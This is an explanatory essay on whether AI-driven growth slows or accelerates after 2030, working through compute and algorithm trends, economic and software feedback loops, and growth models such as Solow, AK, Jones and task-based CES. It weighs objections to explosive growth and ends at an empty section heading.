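# After 2030: whether AI growth slows down or pays for its own acceleration

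## The two branches and the loop that separates them

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since the early 2010s, and much of the improvement came from developers using more and better chips, more electricity, more money and more researchers each year. In many forecasts, these inputs keep growing at close to their present pace until about 2030. After that, the pace becomes very hard to sustain, because the next tenfold increase would take up a noticeable share of the world's factories, power plants and savings. AI progress could then follow one of two branches. On the slow branch, growth in AI's inputs falls and further progress takes much longer, possibly decades. On the accelerating branch, AI automates more and more work, which raises economic growth, and part of the extra output goes into making more and better AI, which raises growth again.

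Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman, who forecast AI trends at the research organisation Epoch AI, described this fork in an episode of Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours* from 4 September 2025. They extended existing trends in straight lines, and expect somebody to have trained a model with about 1e29 FLOP by 2030. FLOP counts arithmetic operations and is the usual unit for compute, the computing power that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI systems. Such a training run would be a thousand times larger than those of 2025. For comparison, OpenAI trained its language model GPT-4 with roughly ten thousand times as much compute as GPT-2, released four years earlier. AI companies' revenue was in the tens of billions of dollars a year at the time of the episode, and if it only doubled every year it would reach several hundred billion by 2030. They argue that this could be enough to raise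 US economic growth from about 2% a year to perhaps 4%.

The compute figure is near the fast end of their own assumptions. A thousandfold rise in five years requires fourfold growth each year, yet in the same conversation they expect growth in training runs to drop from fivefold a year to between 2.5-fold and threefold once the runs stop getting longer. Two more years at fivefold and three at threefold would multiply compute by 675, which is close. Threefold growth from the start would push the date to about 2032. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, also arrives at 1e29 by extending trends, and estimates that the chip cluster for such a run would cost more than $100 billion.

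At 2030 the story "bifurcates", with some hesitation about which way it goes. Perhaps everything slows radically and further scaling takes a very long time. Or AI keeps automating more tasks, growth rates rise, and the added production goes back into AI. The conversation also offers a rule of thumb for the second case: to add one percentage point to growth in a given year, AI has to take over about 1% of the tasks that people do, in that year. Growth then stays high only for as long as AI keeps finding new tasks to take over. (One of the two speakers was much less sure of this rule, and thought the necessary amount of automation might be a good deal higher.)

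Benjamin Todd's essay *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours in March 2025 and updated in October 2026, describes the same fork as a race. Todd uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. He asks whether AI can earn enough to pay for its next round of training before nobody can afford one, and whether it can contribute to research on algorithms before the field runs out of people to hire. He expects the answers around 2028–2032. By the time of his update, annualised revenue at the leading AI developers had reached about $100 billion, ahead of schedule on the Epoch path.

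### Compute, algorithms and researchers

Training a model means feeding data into a network, grading the output, and adjusting the network's parameters (the internal numbers that turn an input into an output) so that the next output is better. Developers repeat this across trillions of pieces of data. With more compute, they can train models with more parameters on more data. They can also make more use of two techniques that took off in 2024: reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which strengthens whatever reasoning led to a correct result, and giving the model longer to think about each question.

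80,000 Hours points out that each tenfold increase in training compute has historically brought a steady gain in performance. Steady progress therefore requires exponentially growing inputs. Suppose that a tenfold increase produces one step of improvement. A developer that wants a step in every round of training has to use 10 units of compute, then 100, then 1,000. If it starts at 10 units and adds only 10 more each round, the next step takes nine rounds and the one after that takes ninety.

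Better algorithms need less compute to reach the same performance. 80,000 Hours estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year and training compute fourfold. Effective compute is the product of the two, so it grows about twelvefold a year, though I would not rely on the exact number.

 

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of the algorithmic factor that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on the scale of the models and the stages of training covered. According to an October 2026 note on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the compute factor can stay at fourfold a year only if training runs take a rising share of the chips.

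Algorithms come from researchers, who face a similar problem, because each discovery tends to make the next one harder. Cunningham and colleagues start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Write $A$ for algorithmic efficiency, $L$ for the amount of research labour and $\dot{A}$ for the rate at which efficiency improves:

$$\dot{A} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how much additional researchers contribute and $\beta$ sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the percentage growth rate, $L^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. Whenever $\beta$ is above zero, past progress lowers this rate, and only growth in $L$ can keep it from falling. If $\lambda$ and $\beta$ both equal one, every doubling of efficiency requires a doubling of researchers to keep the same growth rate. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000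 in March 2025, and another sixteen years at that pace would give it 30 million.

The inputs also depend on each other, since researchers find better algorithms by running experiments and experiments need chips. Sevilla and Edelman think that if growth in compute fell to a tenth of its current speed, algorithmic progress would probably fall to about a tenth as well. 80,000 Hours expects a smaller effect, and guesses that two years' worth of progress would take five to seven if growth in compute and research staff both slowed dramatically. Either way, the slow branch is slower than a forecast of chip supply alone would suggest. The opposite is true if AI can find better algorithms without many large experiments, because research could then accelerate on existing chips.

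### Exponential, superexponential and explosive growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year. Growth is superexponential when that percentage itself rises over time. Explosive growth, in this debate, usually means output growing by 30% a year or more. An economy that grows by a steady 30% a year is therefore explosive but only exponential, while one whose growth rate rises from 2% to 4% over a decade is superexponential for that decade but far from explosive.

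The table starts each economy at an output of 100.

| Annual growth | Output after 10 years | Output after 20 years | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 122 | 149 | 35 years |
| 10% | 259 | 673 | 7.3 years |
| 30% | 1,379 | 19,005 | 2.6 years |
| 2% in the first year, then 2 points more every year | 280 | 4,130 | ever shorter |

The last row shows an invented superexponential path. After ten years, the economy on this path is close in size to the one growing at a steady 10%. Its growth crosses the explosive threshold in year fifteen, and after twenty years it is about six times larger than the 10% economy.

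In some models of AI, growth reaches infinity by a fixed date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that superexponential growth does not require this. In the equation that most modellers use, $\dot{A} = kA^{r}$, growth is exponential when $r$ is exactly one and reaches infinity in finite time when $r$ is any larger. But $\dot{A} = A \log A$ grows faster than any exponential and still never reaches infinity in finite time. Whether growth can become infinite depends largely on what Ord calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. If an AI system needs at least six months to produce its successor, at most two generations fit into a year, and capability stays finite however large each jump is. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. He expects a superexponential period to end, probably when developers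 can no longer shorten the generation time.

### The economic loop and the software loop

The two halves of Todd's race correspond to two feedback loops. In the economic loop, better AI raises revenue or output, which pays for more chips, power and data, which make better AI. In the software loop, better AI improves algorithms, which make better AI on the same chips.

The economic loop depends on customers, investors and construction. Sevilla and Edelman discuss a rough model in which investors put in about ten times the field's current revenue, and each further tenfold expansion of infrastructure takes a year longer than the one before. So the loop slows down as it grows, at least until AI and robots can do some of the building. The software loop needs no new buildings and could run much faster, but its experiments are limited to a fixed stock of chips.

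Either loop can run without the other. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which better AI raises output, output pays for more training compute, and AI improves again without contributing to the algorithms itself. They also describe the reverse, in which AI rapidly improves at a narrow set of skills that feed back into AI research, such as optimising code, while the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy lag behind. Fast progress inside AI companies is therefore weak evidence about economic growth.

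"Output" in the economic loop can mean a country's gross domestic product (GDP) or one firm's revenue, and Cunningham and colleagues regard the firm's version as self-evidently under way. According to a November 2026 note on Epoch AI's *Publications* page, Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. (These figures are spending, not revenue, and some of the money may have come from investors rather than customers.) The national version is much harder to achieve. Revenue of $100 billion a year is only about a thousandth of world output. A firm of modest size can also quadruple its spending by drawing chips, engineers and savings away from other uses, which the world economy as a whole cannot do. The firm's loop can therefore run for years with little effect on GDP, and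 the limits of the wider economy constrain it only as AI becomes a large part of that economy.

Most technologies feed back into their own improvement to some degree, so the existence of a loop does not determine which branch AI will follow. Cunningham and colleagues use the term self-sustaining acceleration only for AI progress that speeds up even when human labour and all other outside inputs stay fixed. The software loop meets this definition if a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the flow of further improvements by more than 1%, counting every route by which the gain feeds back. If the increase is exactly 1%, growth stays exponential, and if it is smaller, growth fades unless somebody keeps adding inputs.

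The speed of AI progress is a poor guide to which side of that line AI is on. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this with a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics, which measures the strength of the feedback relative to how fast research gets harder. In the model's simplest version, more productive research speeds up progress without changing whether gains amplify themselves. Self-amplification can also begin before any acceleration is visible. The 2020s have so far had rapid progress while inputs grew rapidly, which is compatible with either branch.

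### What a slowdown would look like

AI keeps improving on the slow branch. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that longer construction times would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster at OpenAI from around 2030 to around 2035. Even with that delay, OpenAI's compute would grow by an average of about 50% a year from roughly $15 billion in 2025. Slower timelines can also end in full automation. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median estimate of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work.

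Some scenarios fall between the two branches. In 80,000 Hours' middle scenario, AI has not transformed the economy by 2029 and progress starts to slow, but AI is close enough by then to automate coding in the early 2030s. A fast acceleration could follow within about a year, or a gentler one over three to ten years. The path that Sevilla and Edelman consider most likely also mixes the branches. Infrastructure grows more slowly after 2030, but AI still learns to do every cognitive task by about 2035, and economic growth reaches 10% a year. Explosive growth comes later, probably once large numbers of robots can do physical work.

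Sources disagree about how much the timing matters in these mixed paths. 80,000 Hours argues that the yearly chance of a breakthrough drops substantially if AI cannot contribute to its own research before the inputs slow, so if AI narrowly misses that point, a breakthrough could take decades longer. Sevilla and Edelman treat the slowdown more as a delay, because they think the tasks still left to people in 2030 may not be very far beyond AI's reach.

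## Growth theory: when reinvested output makes growth speed up

Every economy reinvests part of its output. The savings of people and firms pay for machines and buildings, which produce more output to save and reinvest. This loop has run for centuries without producing explosive growth. The usual explanation comes from the economist Robert Solow's 1956 model, and the case for AI-driven acceleration depends on changing one of its assumptions.

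### Reinvestment with a fixed workforce

Let $Y$ be yearly output, $K$ capital (machines, buildings, computers), $L$ the number of workers and $A$ the level of technology in general:

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}, \qquad \dot{K} = sY - \delta K$$

The exponent $\alpha$ gives the percentage rise in output from 1% more capital, and economists usually put it at about a third. People save a share $s$ of output, and a share $\delta$ of the capital wears out each year.

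If the workforce and technology stay fixed, doubling the capital raises output by only 26%, because each machine has fewer people to work with it, but twice as many machines wear out. As capital accumulates, replacing worn-out machines takes up more and more of the savings, until nothing remains for expansion.

Suppose an economy saves 25% of its output, loses 5% of its capital each year and starts with capital worth three years of output. If output is 100, it saves 25 and uses 15 of that to replace lost capital, which leaves 10 to add to a capital stock of 300. Capital grows by 3.3% that year and output by 1.1%. Growth then declines, and it ends once capital is worth five years of output, with output only 29% above its starting level. If the economy saved more, output would reach a higher level, but growth would still end.

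Rich countries have kept growing anyway because technology kept making workers more productive. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economists' models of advanced AI, puts the productivity gain at about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

### When machines do all the work

Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do. The economy can then build its own workforce, and doubling the number of machines doubles output:

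$$Y = AK, \qquad \frac{\dot{K}}{K} = sA - \delta$$

Economists call this the AK model. Here $A$ is output per unit of capital, which Trammell and Korinek interpret as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Growth equals the saving rate times $A$, minus depreciation. It does not depend on the capital stock $K$, so growth no longer slows as machines accumulate.

It can still be slow. The table uses a 25% saving rate throughout.

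| Output per unit of capital | Depreciation | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 5% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 5% | 20% |

In the top row, all work is automated, but a machine takes three years to produce output worth its own cost, and growth is about 3%. In the middle row, a machine takes only one year, but a fifth of all machines wear out each year, and computer chips wear out even faster than that. Even the bottom row falls short of the 30% growth that counts as explosive. At this saving rate, reaching 30% would require output per unit of capital of 1.4 if depreciation is 5%, or 2 if it is 20%.

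Full automation therefore brings explosive growth only if machines also repay their cost quickly or keep improving. If the machines in the top row become 2% more productive every year, growth in the capital stock reaches 10% a year after about 30 years and 30% after about 72. If they improve by 10% a year, growth reaches those rates after about 6 and 15 years. Any steady rate of improvement eventually makes growth superexponential, but how soon growth becomes explosive depends heavily on that rate.

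*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) roughly estimates how fast AI workers could repay their cost. It calibrates a production function to the US economy of 2019, with an exponent of 0.7 on labour, then holds technology fixed and lets savers buy digital workers as well as ordinary capital. It prices a digital worker at about $15,000, based on a published estimate that the human brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second and the cost of AI chips at the time. In the terms of the AK model, the paper's formula then implies an output per unit of capital of about 1.5, so a saving rate of 20% is enough for 30% growth before depreciation.

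The result is very sensitive to the price of a digital worker. At $150,000 each, which corresponds to a higher estimate of the brain's computation, the formula gives growth of only 6%. The calculation also leaves out robots. If every digital worker needed an industrial robot, which Erdil and Besiroglu price at around $100,000, growth would be about 7%. If depreciation were 30% a year, the saving rate would have to double to 40%, a level that some East Asian countries have reached. On the other hand, Erdil and Besiroglu expect the price of computation to halve roughly every 2.5 years, which would make it ten times cheaper in a little over eight years. They do not strongly endorse the estimate. I read it mainly as a sign that cheap cognitive labour could be enough to pass the threshold, but that expensive robots could prevent this.

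Savers could also respond to faster growth by consuming more now. Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving cannot fall quickly enough to cancel superexponential growth. Automation might even raise the saving rate, since people who live off capital tend to save more than people who live off wages.

Automation could still happen even if machines don't get cheaper. If a machine that can do any job has a fixed price and wages keep rising, employers will eventually find it worth buying. For this reason, Trammell and Korinek expect rapid growth at some point, whether or not AI improves quickly in the near term. If AI improves slowly, growth could stay slow and still accelerate eventually, possibly long after 2030.

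### How much technology research can buy

So far technology has either stood still or improved at a rate chosen in advance. In reality somebody has to pay for the improvement. The Jones equation applies to technology in general as well as to algorithms, and puts its growth rate at

$$g_A = L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Suppose research effort $L$ doubles once and then stays constant. Technology $A$ at first grows faster than before. But as $A$ rises, new ideas become harder to find, and growth falls back to its old rate once $A^{\beta}$ has risen by the same factor as $L^{\lambda}$, which leaves technology higher by a factor of $2^{\lambda/\beta}$. The ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ is therefore the returns to research, the percentage gain in technology that a 1% rise in effort eventually brings. If research effort instead grows steadily at a rate $n$, technology eventually grows at a rate $rn$.

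*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) presents evidence from many industries, products and firms that research effort has risen substantially while research productivity has fallen sharply. Its best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Sustaining it takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

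Erdil and Besiroglu take from this work an $r$ of about 0.32 for US technology as a whole, which means research effort had to grow about three times as fast as technology. At that value, permanently doubling research effort would eventually raise technology by 25%.

Research can yield high returns even as ideas get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the research workforce in semiconductors has grown a fifth as fast as the efficiency of chips, which implies an $r$ of about 5 if the industry did not benefit from discoveries made elsewhere. At that value, an 18-fold rise in research would double efficiency about 21 times. The economy-wide $r$ is much lower because it averages over many activities in which research achieves far less.

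There is also a dispute about what the economy-wide figure measures. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a magazine essay, suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell instead. If good ideas fail to reach the market, aggregate productivity will grow slowly even when research goes well, and an $r$ calculated from it will understate what researchers discover. But I doubt this makes 0.32 a poor guide to economic growth, because ideas from automated research would face the same obstacles to being sold unless AI also removes them.

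### The combined condition

Now let output pay for both machines and research. Let $a$ be the output exponent of all inputs that the economy can accumulate by spending output on them:

$$Y \propto A K^{a}$$

If people still do essential work, or if land is scarce, $a$ is below one. Suppose research spending is a fixed share of output. When output grows at a rate $g$, so does research spending, and technology eventually grows at $rg$. Capital grows at some rate $g_K$. Adding the two contributions gives

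$$g = r g + a g_K \quad\Longrightarrow\quad g = \frac{a}{1-r}\, g_K$$

If $a + r$ is greater than one, the fraction is greater than one and output grows faster than capital. Output per unit of capital then rises, so the same saving rate adds a larger percentage to the capital stock. This raises $g_K$, and $g$ rises with it. If $a + r$ is less than one, output grows more slowly than capital, and growth fades much as it does in the Solow model. If the sum is exactly one, growth stays exponential.

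(This derivation takes $r$ to be below one. If $r$ is above one, research that output pays for accelerates even when extra capital contributes nothing to production.)

Erdil and Besiroglu give a longer proof that, in their version of the model, growth accelerates towards infinity if and only if $a + r > 1$. Trammell and Korinek give an equivalent condition for an economy with fully automated research. As with Ord's equations, the infinity means only that some assumption must fail along the way.

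The same formula produces both branches. In the next table, $a$ is 0.8, so 20% of income goes to workers, land or other inputs that the economy cannot build more of. Output initially grows by 5% a year, depreciation is 5%, and technology responds immediately to research spending.

| Years from the start | Growth if $r = 0.3$ (sum 1.1) | Growth if $r = 0.1$ (sum 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
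| 20 | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| 40 | 9.4% | 3.3% |
| 60 | 14.4% | 2.7% |
| 80 | 27.2% | 2.3% |

The two economies end up on different branches, but they separate slowly. After twenty years their growth rates differ by less than three percentage points, and real data would contain recessions and measurement errors of a similar size. The accelerating economy takes about 82 years to reach 30% growth, and any delay in research would lengthen this. With $a$ at 0.95 and $r$ at 0.32, growth would take about 33 years to rise from 5% to 30%. One can therefore infer little from the condition alone about whether an acceleration would arrive soon after 2030. One also needs to know the starting growth rate and how quickly machines repay their cost.

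With $r$ at 0.32, the exponent $a$ has to exceed 0.68 for growth to speed up. In today's economy, the exponent on capital is only about a third, so even if output could buy all the research, $a + r$ would be about 0.65, below the required 1. Growth therefore still depends on a growing supply of people.

Full automation would change this a great deal. The standard replication argument is that copying every factory, office, machine and artificial worker should double output with the same technology. This makes $a$ equal to one and the sum 1.32. If natural resources take 5% of income and nobody can make more of them, $a$ is 0.95 and the sum is 1.27. The sum would stay above one for any $r$ greater than 0.05, so the estimate from Bloom and colleagues could be several times too high without reversing the conclusion for a fully automated economy. I think the uncertainty about $a$ matters more,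 since no one has observed an economy in which machines do all the work.

### Automating production and automating research

Trammell and Korinek find that automating production raises growth in nearly all the models they review, while automating research alone may not. The combined condition shows why. Once machines can do all the work in production, $a$ is close to one, so even weak returns to research make growth speed up. If AI automates only research and people remain essential in production, extra machines without extra workers add very little output, so $a$ is close to zero and $r$ has to exceed one on its own for growth to speed up.

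The economy-wide estimate of about a third is far below that. It implies that with a constant population, automated research would not even sustain exponential growth. With a growing population, automated research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from one third of the population growth rate to one half. If the population grew by 1% a year, technology growth would rise from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

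There could still be a large temporary boom. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if AI software matched the human brain in ability and efficiency. The computing capacity had been doubling about every ten months, and five more years at that pace would multiply it by 64. With $r$ at a third, a 64-fold increase in research effort would eventually make technology four times as good. If that improvement were spread over twenty years, technology would grow by about 7% a year, and growth would then slow down unless something else sustained it.

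Automated research might also have much better returns than human research. A large AI system can work with more information at once than separate human brains can, so it may waste less effort as research expands. Developers can copy their best model, whereas a growing human research workforce has to draw on less able people. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Ekerdt and Wu that corrects for this decline in ability and puts $r$ at about 0.6, nearly twice the usual figure but still too low for research alone to make growth speed up.

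The returns in computing look more favourable. Besides the figure of 5 for semiconductors, Trammell and Korinek infer an $r$ above one for software, because the computation needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year, while the number of AI researchers has taken somewhat longer than a year to double. The software loop could therefore accelerate even if research in the rest of the economy could not. Both figures would be lower if they counted discoveries borrowed from other fields, and the software figure would be lower still if it counted inputs other than researchers, notably the chips for experiments.

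Some obstacles do not show up in $r$. The data identify only the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$, so both could be large or both tiny. If both are tiny, extra researchers hardly speed up progress in any given year, perhaps because experiments have to happen one after another. Research may also need information from ordinary economic activity, such as what people learn on the job. Millions of virtual researchers would then have to wait for the economy to generate it.

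The incentives of private firms are a further obstacle. A firm invests in a better process because it expects to profit until a rival overtakes it. If automated research helps rivals do so sooner, the firm has less reason to invest. In one model that Trammell and Korinek review, partly automating research lowers growth. I find this less worrying than the other two, because governments can fund research directly when private profits are too small.

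Even where automated research cannot sustain an acceleration, it could help start one. Faster research would presumably bring forward the robots and software that automate production, which would raise $a$. Trammell and Korinek think a temporary research boom might become permanent in this way. Whether growth slows down or keeps accelerating after 2030 would then depend largely on whether the boom lasts long enough to get production over the threshold.

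### Objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu review three arguments for explosive growth and nine against. Two of the arguments for it, the combined condition and the cheap digital worker, are described above. The third is that even incomplete automation could raise output greatly if it happened quickly.

They rate how likely each objection is to prevent explosive growth. "Unlikely" stands for a probability of 10–33% and "very unlikely" for 1–10%.

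| Objection | How it could keep growth below 30% | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Governments restrict the training or use of AI | Unlikely |
| Scarce inputs | Land, energy or slow construction limits output | Unlikely |
| Slow automation | The hardest tasks take decades longer than the easiest | Unlikely |
| Unreliable AI | Firms cannot trust AI to work without supervision | Unlikely |
| Measurement | GDP statistics miss much of the growth | Unlikely |
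| Harder research | Returns to research are lower than current estimates | Very unlikely |
| Taste for human work | Customers insist on people for some services | Very unlikely |
| Past technologies | Electricity and computers did not raise trend growth | Very unlikely |
| Physical limits | The laws of physics cap energy and computation | Very unlikely |

Physical limits must end rapid growth at some point, so the dispute is about when. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that people use only a tiny fraction of the sunlight reaching the Earth, which would leave room for energy use to grow about a thousandfold. Physics would also permit around $10^{40}$ computing operations a year on Earth, enough for about $10^{17}$ virtual workers, or about ten million per living person. Neither limit is close enough to prevent a boom from starting.

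Land is a tighter limit. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the roughly 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If output could grow only in proportion to the land it used, it could grow about 67-fold. An economy growing by 30% a year would reach that limit in about sixteen years. That would count as explosive growth, but it might end within a generation. More efficient use of land would extend it.

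Scarce resources could start to slow growth before they run out. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources account for less than 5% of income and that this share is not rising much. If machines became abundant while resources did not, the share would rise and $a$ would fall. With $r$ at 0.32, growth would stop accelerating when the share reached about 32%. That is far above today's share, but I do not think we can infer much from today's share about an economy many times larger.

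The speed of construction could also limit growth. Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, which sustained growth of around 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%. Explosive growth would require twice that peak, which they consider plausible if AI helps with the building. I am less confident, because China was largely installing technology that already existed elsewhere, while an automated economy would have to scale up industries that are new everywhere.

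The growth models provide a good answer to the objection from past technologies. Electricity and computers made workers more productive, but investing in them could not produce more workers. AI that replaces workers would remove that restriction, but only if it replaces them across most of the economy. If AI turns out to be another tool for a fixed workforce, the record of earlier technologies becomes relevant again.

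Automation could be slow enough to prevent explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a 10,000-fold rise in output spread evenly over 80 years, which is about 12% growth a year and not explosive. Over 35 years, the same rise would average 30% a year. They think the slowest plausible case is about 30 to 40 years between the first noticeable economic effects and full automation, which would put growth close to the explosive threshold. They add that growth would probably be concentrated near the end, when automation removes the last bottlenecks.

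Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" (33–66% on their scale) if AI can do most or all economic tasks. They consider any probability below 20% unreasonably low.

That verdict relies on the objections being correlated. If they were all independent, and each had the middle probability of its range (roughly 20% for the five "unlikely" objections and 5% for the four "very unlikely" ones), the chance that none of them blocks explosive growth would be only about 27%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the chance is higher because the objections share causes. If large numbers of AI systems are very good at solving problems, they will probably find ways around several bottlenecks at once. This seems right to me for scarce inputs and slow automation, but less convincing for regulation, because more capable AI might also give governments stronger reasons to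 restrict it.

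## Growth theory: why the tasks left to people can hold growth back

The condition $a + r > 1$ takes the exponent $a$ as given. Today $a is about a third, and full automation would bring it close to one. Much of the dispute about AI and growth concerns economies in between, where machines do perhaps 80% or 95% of the work and $a$ depends on how much production needs the work left to people. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) studies this question with a model that divides production into tasks.

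### Output as a chain of tasks

Making a car takes design, welding, painting, transport, sales and many other tasks. If $y_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that the economy performs, total output is

$$Y = \left(\int_0^1 y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

This is a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. The integral adds up the contributions of all tasks, and the elasticity $\sigma$ sets how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When $\sigma$ is below one, the exponent inside the integral is negative, so a task with very large output adds almost nothing to the sum and a scarce task dominates it. Total output then stays finite even if output of most tasks is unlimited. When $\sigma$ is one or more, unlimited output of a single task makes total output unlimited.

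A low $\sigma$ means that one task, such as welding, is a poor substitute for another, such as sales. Within a task that machines can do, the model still treats machines and people as perfect substitutes.

The value of $\sigma$ also determines how spending shifts as machines improve. Suppose that machine tasks and human tasks each account for half of all costs, and machine tasks become ten times cheaper. If $\sigma$ is one, the split stays at half and half. Human tasks end up with 83% of costs if $\sigma$ is 0.3, and 91% if it is zero. Economists call this shift Baumol's cost disease: as the improving parts of the economy get cheaper, most of the money goes to the parts that do not improve. Growth then depends on what Aghion and colleagues call "essential and yet hard to improve".

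In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) set $\sigma$ at 0.3. They cite a survey of earlier estimates that puts substitution between capital and labour as a whole at 0.3, and newer studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. In their model, these estimates are upper limits on $\sigma$, because firms also replace labour with capital by automating more tasks.

They find further support in the history of computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of US private business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily take the place of other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. This is good evidence about computers as businesses have used them so far, but weaker evidence about AI, which might let computers take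 over many tasks they could not do before.

### How much partial automation can achieve

When $\sigma$ is zero, production needs tasks in fixed proportions. For example, a care service might need an hour of paperwork for every hour of visits. If software did all the paperwork at no cost, staff could spend their whole day on visits, which would at most double their output. If paperwork had taken up 90% of their time, output could rise tenfold. Spread over 20 years, a tenfold rise is growth of about 12% a year, after which automating the paperwork adds no further growth.

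The general formula is similar. Suppose people do a share $h$ of all tasks, machines do the rest for free, and all $L$ workers move to the human tasks. Each of those tasks then gets $L/h$ workers, the machine tasks drop out of the sum, and output reaches

$$Y_{\max} = \frac{L}{h^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

The table starts from an economy in which people do everything.

| Share of tasks automated | Rise in output if $\sigma = 0$ | Average growth over 20 years | Rise in output if $\sigma = 0.3$ | Average growth over 20 years |
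|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 3.5% | 2.7-fold | 5.1% |
| 90% | 10-fold | 12% | 27-fold | 18% |
| 99% | 100-fold | 26% | 720-fold | 39% |

These are upper limits, since real machines cost money and some displaced workers would not find their way into the remaining tasks.

Once machine work is free, the limit rises only when $h$ falls. If machines take over a fraction $x$ of the remaining tasks each year, the limit grows by about $x/(1-\sigma)$ a year. With $x$ at 2% and $\sigma$ at 0.3, that comes to 2.9%, whether people still do 90% of tasks or only 10%. This is how Aghion and colleagues get steady growth out of steady automation. Growth accelerates only if $x$ itself rises, and if automation stops, growth falls back to the rate at which people get better at the tasks they still do. (Sevilla and Edelman's rule of thumb, one point of growth for every 1% of tasks automated in a year,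 is the fixed-proportions version of this result.)

Jones and Tonetti think past growth worked in much the same way. They estimate that machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. Their accounting also shows why the gains from automating a task come slowly. A firm normally switches to a machine when it becomes as cheap as a worker, so the firm gains nothing at first. The gains grow over time because machine productivity has risen about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than human productivity. After 20 years at that rate, the machine does the task for about half of what a worker would cost.

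Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. They find that 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (the part of growth that more capital and labour cannot explain) between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. The exact figure deserves little weight because they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool estimate which tasks machines did in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half of that estimate, other causes could explain up to 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points of yearly productivity growth.

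### Jones's two scenarios

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) assumes that AI will be transformative and asks what would happen if machines could do every task a human can. He outlines one scenario in which AI drastically accelerates growth and another in which AI is "business as usual", and he considers both possible (quoted in Kling 2026, *AI links, 8/21/2026*).

The case for business as usual extends the objection by drawing on past technologies. US income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, and even inventions that automated parts of research did not change the trend. Perhaps the economy needed every major invention of the period just to keep growing at 2%. Desktop computer users today have about 100 million times as many transistors as users had in the 1970s, but they are nowhere near 100 million times more productive, because they still have to decide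 what to compute.

In the fast scenario, AI takes over cognitive tasks and robots take over physical ones. Jones thinks growth could well accelerate this way, but only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, his term for essential tasks that limit overall output. The large gains therefore come late. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), as its title suggests, draws a firmer conclusion from Jones's essay than his two scenarios support.

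A calculation by Jones and Tonetti shows how small the early gains could be. Suppose AI became infinitely productive at a set of tasks that now accounts for a share $s$ of GDP. Output would rise by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Software is about 2% of GDP, so if $\sigma$ is 0.3, unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1%. Cognitive labour earns perhaps a third of GDP, and automating all of it would raise GDP by about 19%.

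The 19% figure assumes that every displaced cognitive worker stays idle, because the formula holds everything else in the economy fixed, including the amount of work that goes into the remaining tasks. The rest of the labour force also earns about a third of GDP, so if the displaced workers joined it and were just as productive, labour in the remaining tasks would double. The same production function would then give a gain of about 48%, even without new machines. The result also depends heavily on $\sigma$. Under the original formula, output rises by 50% if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and more than triples if it is 0.75. Even a one-time gain of 48% would not be a growth explosion, since spread over 20 years it would add about two percentage points to annual growth.

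### Simulating the weak links

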